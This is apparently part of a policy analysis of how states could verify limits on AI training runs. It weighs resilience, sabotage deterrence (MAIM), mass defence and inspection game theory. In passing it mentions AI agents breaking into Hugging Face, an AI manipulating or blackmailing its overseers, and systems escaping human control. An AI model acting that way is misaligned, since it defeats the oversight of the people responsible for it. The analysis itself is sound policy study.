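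Frelinger and Mueller (2026) have since proposed a strategy of resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop counters to a rival's AI-enabled forces. They do not propose slowing AI development or trying to win a race to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that a country that copes well with AI accidents and misuse may gain more from AI in the long run.

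Mazarr would combine resilience with American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI programmes. He expects AI to advance gradually and unevenly, so that neither country suddenly gains an absolute advantage, and wants each to be able to absorb shocks. His plan would still depend on watching the rival and keeping up with it. He expects intelligence about AI to become more important than reporting on foreign armed forces, and he wants the United States to keep investing so that it does not fall decisively behind. A country that kept to a limit on training might not be able to catch up with one that broke it.

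Resilience can make verification harder. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure so that nobody can destroy it in a surprise attack. But satellites can reliably find data centres only above about 10 MW, so a country that split a 40 MW site into eight 5 MW sites would also hide it from anyone checking compliance with a limit on computation. Stronger walls and spare power supplies would interfere less with verification.

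These proposals might make a rival's modest lead tolerable, but a government cannot know in advance how large a lead it could survive, because it cannot test its defences against weapons its rival has not yet invented.

### A system its makers cannot stop

Protection against loss of control has to work even when the people who built the system have misjudged it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say the danger is greatest in an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. People would then depend on each model to build a more capable one safely, with little human oversight. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the machine learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's observation that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. This is a reason for concern, but nobody can measure the risk directly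 until such systems exist.

Ordinary protection should help against less capable systems. Secure software and properly isolated test computers would make incidents like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents less likely or less harmful. But a defence that stops 95% of attacks by one model may stop far fewer by its successor. A more capable system can look for weaknesses that the designers missed, so good results against today's models are weak evidence of how the defence would perform later.

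Some protections do not require people to outthink an AI system. Fearon, writing about attacks on nuclear forces, points out that even a superintelligent AI would have to obey the laws of physics and could not predict a coin toss from information it did not have. Physical limits also make an isolated computer hard to reach, and a system stops running if somebody cuts the power to every computer it uses. However, Fearon says he does not know what could be done if an AI could manipulate or blackmail the people in charge of isolated systems. To cut the power, a government also has to know where every copy is running, so hidden data centres would still be a problem.

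If even one secret training run could produce a system that nobody can stop, a country cannot tolerate any such runs. Protection may make weaker models tolerable, but nobody knows how much computation separates them from a dangerous one, so a defender could not tell beforehand whether a particular run would produce one.

### Drexler's case for defence on a huge scale

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks discussions of this kind underestimate what AI could build. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he predicts that AI will let governments design and deploy complex systems quickly and in enormous numbers. He argues that asking whether a technology favours attack or defence is misleading, because the question assumes both sides deploy similar amounts of it.

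Suppose an interceptor misses 95% of the time. A defender with one interceptor for each missile would stop only 5% of missiles. With 100 for each missile, the defender would stop a given missile 99.4% of the time, provided the interceptors fail independently. If AI made interceptors cheap enough, defence could work even if each one cost more than the missile it was meant to stop. This is a serious answer to the usual complaint about missile defence, but a single design fault could still defeat all 100 interceptors.

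Drexler expects such defences to neutralise existing weapons and prevent new ones only "together with verification". His argument requires verification because a rival with the same factories could otherwise build 100 times as many missiles and cancel the defender's advantage in numbers.

The speed he predicts also leaves less time for checking. In the earlier example of a missile silo, construction took 24 months, a response took 12, and analysts had six months to be sure of what they saw. If AI made both construction and response ten times faster, they would take 2.4 and 1.2 months, and the analysts would have to be sure within 1.2 months, five times faster than before. If they still needed six months, the silo would have been ready for more than three months by the time they reached a conclusion.

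Drexler expects AI to speed up verification too. He thinks countries could change their armed forces within years, or possibly months, and wants governments to prepare plans now for adoption late in an arms race but before a crisis. In Project Glasswing, AI quickly found thousands of flaws but people took much longer to repair them, which gives some reason to doubt that timeline. He could fairly reply that he has in mind AI that can also do the repairs. But governments would still have to agree on who may inspect what, which has historically taken years. They would also have to get through the transition without either side deploying a defence that made a first strike attractive.

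In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler argues that AI-supported verification could distinguish defensive forces from offensive ones, which is Jervis's condition for stability between rivals. He proposes weapons with precise limits on what they can do, and "structured transparency", which would let each side check agreed facts while keeping other information secret. A physical limit would be useful here because, for example, an interceptor that can fly only 20 km is little threat to a country 500 km away. A software limit is much weaker, because the owner could remove it in an update.

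Drexler also hopes to win over arms manufacturers by showing that they could use much of their existing technology to build defences. This makes the distinction harder to maintain, because if the technologies overlap that much, the manufacturers could also switch back to building weapons. Inspectors would then need to know what a factory could produce next month as well as what it is producing now.

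Drexler's most striking example of protection is a form of monitoring. If nobody could stop an engineered pandemic once it had begun, he suggests, advanced AI could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and intervene before anyone made the germ. He offers this as an illustration and gives no evidence that it would work. Such monitoring would be far more intrusive than the inspections the United States rejected in 2001, and he acknowledges that it raises "dystopian prospects".

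He also assumes that people can steer the AI. Defences built by steerable systems might protect a country against a hostile government or a terrorist. They cannot solve the problem of loss of control unless developers have already solved much of it.

### Threatening to sabotage the project

Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), an arrangement in which states deter each other from seeking dominance through *superintelligence*, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If one state's project seemed likely to give it dominance, rivals would threaten to sabotage the project and, if necessary, do so. They might start by secretly interfering with training runs and escalate to destroying data centres.

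The threat of sabotage might prevent a dangerous model from being finished, but it would not make a finished one less harmful, so it is not a protective deployment. A state with interceptors may survive discovering a hidden missile late, but a state that relies on sabotage needs intelligence good enough to find a rival's project before it succeeds and to judge how close it is.

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that intelligence services can reliably track a rival's AI progress. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that chips and data centres are a poor guide to progress because a better training method can matter as much as hardware. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that cost much less than its American rivals. Progress may also be too fast for spies to follow, or spread over too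 many laboratories. A spy sent to monitor a project looks much like one sent to steal it. A government might attack a harmless cloud-computing project or miss the one that mattered. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* similarly questions whether states could identify the critical threshold in time.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI, whose researchers drafted the treaty with a limit of 10^24 operations, criticises the threshold Hendrycks suggested for an attack, which was fully automated AI research. Companies approach this gradually, and no single step clearly justifies an attack. The proposal is also circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.

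Sabotage might only delay a project. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy, and MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues thought that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. They feared that both governments would watch each other so anxiously that a misunderstanding could start a war.

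Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would create these dangers whether or not anyone adopted their proposal. They expect governments to spy on each other's projects and prepare to disrupt them, so they think it would be safer to discuss in advance what would provoke an attack. This is reasonable, but an agreed threshold for attack does not make a hidden project easier to find.

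In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that MAIM lacks features that make nuclear deterrence work, such as a clear line that an attacker must not cross. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is meant to stop a project in advance, so it doesn't depend on retaliation or on the victim knowing who was responsible. They add that a threat can deter without a precise threshold. The United States, for example, has never said exactly which cyberattacks might bring a nuclear response. They also expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to act. That expectation rests on projections, and their case would be much weaker if recursion took only weeks.

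They argue that even if sabotage failed to stop a determined rival, the rival would have to spend money protecting its data centres, and its refusal to be transparent would reveal its intentions. They see the threat of sabotage as a way to persuade governments to accept verification, including checks on where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. This partly answers MIRI's charge of circularity, since states could begin with espionage and vague warnings and move on to inspections later. But governments would be most likely to attack the wrong project in the early period, when they knew least.

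MAIM also conflicts with the resilience that Mazarr recommends. It works only while data centres remain vulnerable, so Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting them in ways that rivals might see as a serious escalation. A country that hid or hardened its data centres to survive sabotage would weaken its rival's deterrent and give that rival a reason to strike before the work was finished. MIRI would set the limit earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Governments could detect violations of that limit more easily, but they would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

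## How the parties' incentives change the answer for AI

The fourth premise of Reagan's argument is that the defence removes any gain from cheating. This is hard to accept for AI, because the owner of a secretly trained model can still profit from it when everyone else is protected. How badly the premise fails depends on who might cheat and what they want.

### The chance of detection that deters a cheat

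Suppose that a party gains *g* if it cheats and nobody notices, and loses *c* if somebody catches it, both compared with keeping the agreement. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating brings (1 − p)g − pc on average. A party that cares only about the average will comply if this is zero or less, which means:

p ≥ g/(g + c)

The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates. If a secret training run brings a gain *g* of 100 points, 60 from military advantage and 40 commercial, and the penalty *c* is 25, the chance of detection has to be at least 0.8 to deter the run. If other countries protect themselves so well that the military advantage disappears, *g* falls to 40 and the required chance falls to about 0.62, so verification still has to catch more than three secret runs in five. Raising *c* to 100 would do more, because a chance of 0.5 would then be enough even with no protection.

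Protection may also weaken the penalty, because a country that feels safe has less reason to impose sanctions that hurt its own trade. If *c* drops from 25 to 10 while *g* drops to 40, the required chance of detection returns to 0.8, its level without protection.

The formula also assumes that a cheater loses its whole gain when somebody catches it. Inspectors who find a hidden missile can watch its owner destroy it, but the owner of a finished model can keep a copy. If the cheater keeps a fraction *k* of its gain after detection, the condition becomes:

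p ≥ g/[(1 − k)g + c]

When *k* is one half, deterring cheating in the protected case requires a detection probability of about 0.89. In the unprotected case, the required probability is above 1, so even certain detection would not deter cheating. Verification therefore has to catch a training run before it ends, or the penalty has to outweigh whatever the cheater keeps.

Commercial cheating is easier to detect in one respect, because a company cannot earn much from a model that nobody knows about. If selling the model has a 50% chance of exposing the cheating and separate monitoring has an independent 25% chance, the combined chance is 62.5%, just enough for the protected case. But the company could claim to have found a cheaper training method, or keep the model in-house to design better products. Exposure through sales also comes after the training run has finished.

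### Why a protected country may stop looking

In 1962, Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation analysed what an inspector should do with fewer inspections than there are chances to cheat. In a small version of this game, the inspector has one inspection to use over two periods, and the cheater gains one point by escaping and loses one if caught. An inspector who always comes in the same period leaves the other free for cheating. The inspector's best plan is to come in the first period one time in three, but the cheater can still expect to gain a third of a point. Continuous monitoring of a data centre avoids this problem, while a small yearly quota of visits does not.

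The political scientist George Tsebelis pointed out in 1989 that heavier penalties may not reduce cheating if the inspector can choose how often to inspect. The inspector doesn't inspect when cheating is rare and always inspects when it is common, so the two sides settle at a rate of cheating where an inspection is just worth the effort.

He was not writing about protection, but his reasoning implies that it can lead to more cheating. Suppose a country loses 2 points by inspecting and avoids 20 points of harm by catching a violation. Inspecting is worthwhile only if the chance of cheating is above 10%, so cheating settles at about that rate. If protection halves the harm, inspecting is worthwhile only above 20%, and cheating settles there instead. Each violation does half as much damage but happens twice as often, so the country is no safer on average.

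A treaty can prevent this by fixing the amount of inspection in advance. Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir explain in their survey "Inspection Games" (2002) that an inspector who publicly commits to a rate of inspection can deter cheating that would otherwise occur, even though the inspection dates stay secret. A protected country has particular reason to want inspection written into the treaty, because it will be tempted to neglect optional monitoring.

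### What winning is worth

Drexler, whose case for AI-built defences also relies on verification, gives a simple set of payoffs in *Coercive Cooperation*. If two great powers cooperate, each gets 95. If one achieves domination, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both pursue domination, he lists the payoff as "±100?" to show deep uncertainty. Valuing that arms race at the midpoint, 0, is a further assumption.

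If a detected cheat leads to the arms race, a party that cheats expects (1 − *p*) × 100, which is no better than 95 once *p*, the chance of detection, reaches 5%. Even poor intelligence might detect cheating that often. Drexler puts the two values, 95 and 100, close together because he expects AI to bring material abundance, which would leave a victor little more to gain. He concedes that his figures may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or the recovery of sacred national territory. If winning is worth 200, the required chance of detection rises to about 53%.

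The potential victim must decide whether to sign at all. If its partner cheats undetected with probability *q* and otherwise complies, signing is worth 95(1 − q) − 100q to the victim. If having no agreement is worth 0, the victim should refuse once *q* exceeds 95/195, or about 49%. Protection improves the victim's case for signing more than it reduces the cheater's temptation. If it cuts the victim's loss from 100 to 40, the victim can accept a chance of cheating of up to about 70%.

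American officials talk as if losing to China on AI would be far worse than a 100-point loss. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI* (2026). In June he had called this America's biggest AI risk, as Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. If the loss is 1,000 points, the United States should refuse a deal once the chance of undetected cheating exceeds about 9%. Public remarks are a poor guide to how a government would negotiate, but they give China reason to expect Washington to demand strict verification.

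Drexler thinks governments reject cooperation mainly because they don't believe it is feasible. He proposes that one side press the other with warnings about where an arms race would lead. In the example, this could work if both governments come to value the race at −50 instead of 0. When winning is worth 200, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating then falls from 53% to 42%, and the victim can accept a 74% chance of undetected cheating. But a government that expects to win the race will not value it at −50.

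### A leader and a follower

Drexler's payoffs are the same for both sides, but the parties to a real agreement would differ in what they could gain from breaking it.

| Party | What a secret run could bring it | What remains if others protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Leading state | A longer lead | Economic advantage, and weapons nobody foresaw |
| Following state | Equality or better, and less dependence on the leader | Much the same |
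| Company | Customers and investment | Nearly all of it |
| State that expects loss of control | Little, because it would share the disaster | Little |
| Third country with no large AI industry | Nothing from another state's run | Nothing |

In November 2026 Bessent said that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chip industry. He also said that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also wants to keep the lead. He wants AI to advance more slowly, but only if the slowdown does not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also supports restrictions on chip exports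 and stronger protection against the theft of models.

Beijing objected to Amodei's essay. A foreign ministry spokesman warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI, and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

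The arithmetic supports part of the Chinese complaint. Suppose an agreement keeps the follower permanently in second place, so cooperation is worth 50 to it instead of 95. Even if winning is worth only 100, the chance of detection needed to deter the follower rises from 5% to 50%. A leader that insists on keeping its lead must therefore also insist on much better verification. Equal limits would make the follower more willing to comply, but the leader would give up an advantage and be more tempted to cheat.

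Export controls can partly replace verification, because a country with fewer chips can hide only smaller training runs. But they also encourage the country that is behind to make chips that no foreign government has counted. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they could buy under licence, while China tried to build its own supply.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed the effect of a lead in "Racing to the Precipice" (2016). In their model, several teams race to build a powerful AI system, and each can move faster by taking less care. If the winner's system fails, every team suffers the same disaster. When two teams know each other's abilities, the leader's chance of building a safe system is:

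s = Δ/e

Here Δ is the leader's advantage in ability, on a scale where full safety takes up one unit. The "enmity" *e* runs from 0, for a team that doesn't care who wins, to 1, for a team that thinks losing is as bad as the disaster. The chance that the leader builds a safe system cannot exceed 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, that chance is 40%. Halving the lead reduces it to 20%, while halving the enmity raises it to 80%.

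Amodei could cite the effect of the lead, and the Chinese foreign ministry could cite the effect of enmity. But the effect of the lead depends on the leader taking as much care as it can without losing its lead, and a real leader might use its advantage to get further ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's abilities, since a leader that knows a rival is close behind will take less care.

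An inspector could therefore make the race worse by reporting how good each side's models are, but not by reporting only whether each side has complied. American supporters of talks with China have stressed the information the talks would provide. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reported former officials' view that talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This is a good argument to make in Washington, but it gives Beijing a reason to reveal less, as Coe and Vaynman's model would predict.

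### Governments and the companies they are supposed to restrain

Governments built the first nuclear weapons, but private companies lead the development of AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's point that competing companies may give too little weight to national interests. A government might sign a limit on training and intend to comply while one of its companies prepares to break it.

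The company's gain is mostly the 40 commercial points, which other countries' protection does not reduce. But its own government can punish it far more severely than a foreign government could punish a state. If the company would lose 160 points through fines or the loss of its licence, a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter it. Companies should therefore be easier to control than states, provided that their government wants to enforce the agreement.

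The American government's position in 2026 was unclear. In September Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead. In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

His administration relied mainly on the voluntary accord it had signed with six companies. On 3 December officials and the companies set dates for carrying it out. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027 they were to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). Auditors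 may make it more likely that somebody notices a problem, but the accord sets no limit on training for them to check, and a company that ignores the accord risks mainly embarrassment.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom and called on developers to improve their models more slowly. Altman agreed, and Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had filed a confidential draft for a share sale and that xAI had raised $20 billion to expand.

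These actions do not prove that the calls were insincere, because a company may want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone. Suppose a company earns 80 points if all slow down, 100 if only its rivals do, 20 if it alone does, and 40 if everyone races. It earns 20 points more by racing whatever its rivals do, but all of them would be better off with an agreement that each could trust the others to keep. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

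Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that Anthropic can set a good example while it races towards superintelligence, since its racing encourages others to race. The example supports his worry, because if the other companies believe that one company will never slow down, each of them will earn more by racing.

Companies also influence how much their government values winning. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* treats the advertisement as part of a longer campaign that served the companies' interests. Anthropic has also argued that democracies must lead in AI. The companies may believe these arguments, and they may be right. But if the arguments raise the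 value a government places on winning from 100 to 200, the chance of detection needed to deter it from cheating rises from 5% to 53%.

### When fear of the technology is enough

A government that expected to lose control of its own model would have little reason to train it secretly. Suppose a secret run ends in loss of control with probability *L*, which is worth −100 points to the cheater, and otherwise ends in a win worth *W*. An undetected run is worth (1 − L)W − 100L on average. The table gives the chance of detection needed to deter a secret run if cooperation is still worth 95 and detection leads to an arms race worth 0.

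| Chance of loss of control, as the cheater sees it | Winning worth 100 | Winning worth 200 | Winning worth 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 53% | 76% |
| 10% | None needed | 44% | 73% |
| 20% | None needed | 32% | 68% |
| 40% | None needed | None needed | 53% |

A party marked "none needed" in the table prefers to comply even if nobody is watching. The agreement is self-enforcing only if its partner has the same preference and each believes this of the other. A government that thinks its partner is about to cheat may start its own run despite the danger.

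Fear of disaster is an unreliable basis for an agreement because it can fade, and the parties could need inspectors once AI began to look safer. For example, if researchers found a better way to control AI systems and the expected chance of disaster fell from 40% to 10%, the required probability of detection when winning is worth 200 would rise from zero to 44%.

Governments may also believe the danger comes from the other side's laboratories. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of losing control depends heavily on how carefully developers train and examine their models. If he is right, an American official could reasonably think a Chinese training run is dangerous and an American one is safe, and a Chinese official could think the reverse. Each would want the other side to stop, but neither would be afraid to cheat.

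There is little public evidence that either government fears loss of control enough to restrain itself. In November Xi said that the two countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control", according to Chinese accounts. But when China's security chief, Chen Yixin, wrote about the risks of AI in September, he warned of what hostile forces could do with it. A government worried about that would want better defences and probably better models of its own.

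Uncertainty about a partner's beliefs is enough to make verification valuable. Suppose verification has a 5% chance of catching a cheat, and a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its partner values winning at 200 points and has no fear of losing control. Otherwise, the partner values winning at 100 and will comply. The agreement is worth 0.8 × 95 − 0.2 × 0.95 × 100, or 57 points. With a 53% chance of detection, either kind of partner would comply, and the agreement would be worth 95. The better verification is therefore worth 38 points to the government, even though it thinks its partner would probably have complied anyway.

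### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The agreements the United States and China reached in 2026 mostly concern conduct that neither has much reason to hide. On 20 November, after the summit in Shenzhen, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The agreement may work fairly well without inspectors, since no leader wants a machine to start a war against his wishes.

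The incentive could change during a war. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, argues that fighting with missiles, lasers and drones requires reactions far faster than a person's. A commander who feared losing a battle because people react too slowly would be tempted to let the software act alone, and nobody outside could see whether it had waited for approval. The parties could also disagree about what counts as "major".

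The planned channel for warnings about AI incidents would help both the United States and China if a dangerous system escaped. Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release as part of the new dialogue (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Sharing test methods gives away little if each side keeps its best models to itself. But a government might well stay silent about an incident if reporting it would reveal a secret training run.

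Other disputes can disrupt even these modest talks. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China.

Ferguson doubts that the two powers will go much further. He considers reliable verification nearly impossible because a government can easily hide or falsify software and training data, and he expects inspections to become opportunities for espionage. He discloses investments in Nvidia and many AI companies, which strict limits would hurt, but his argument should still be judged on its merits. It is strongest against limits on software. A large training run also needs chips, buildings and electricity, which are harder to hide, and deterring cheating requires only a high enough chance of detection. His better point is that neither power is likely to restrain itself while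 Russia, India, North Korea, Israel and private companies pursue the same technology. If such a rival could win the race, cooperation would be worth much less than 95 to both powers.

### Countries without a seat

Most countries could suffer from a secret training run without gaining anything from it. In the table's case where winning is worth 200 points and the cheater expects a 10% chance of losing control, an undetected run is worth 170 points to the cheater on average. A third country that shares the disaster but not the victory loses 10 points on average. Such a country would want much stricter verification than either great power, but Washington and Beijing need not consider its loss when they negotiate a treaty.

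The competition already affects third countries. In November the United States began to require licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using the chips through data centres there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The licences may help Washington track the chips, but they give Beijing no information about how American companies use their own.

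Including such countries could strengthen an agreement. Those that host data centres could report undeclared work, and all could join in penalties. In the first example, if they raised the cheater's loss from 25 to 100, the required chance of detection with protection in place would fall from 62% to about 29%. Xi has called for a framework for AI governance among developing countries, which might give them more influence, although China would also be promoting its own technology. A treaty between only Washington and Beijing would not oblige Malaysia to let either side's inspectors into a data centre on its territory.
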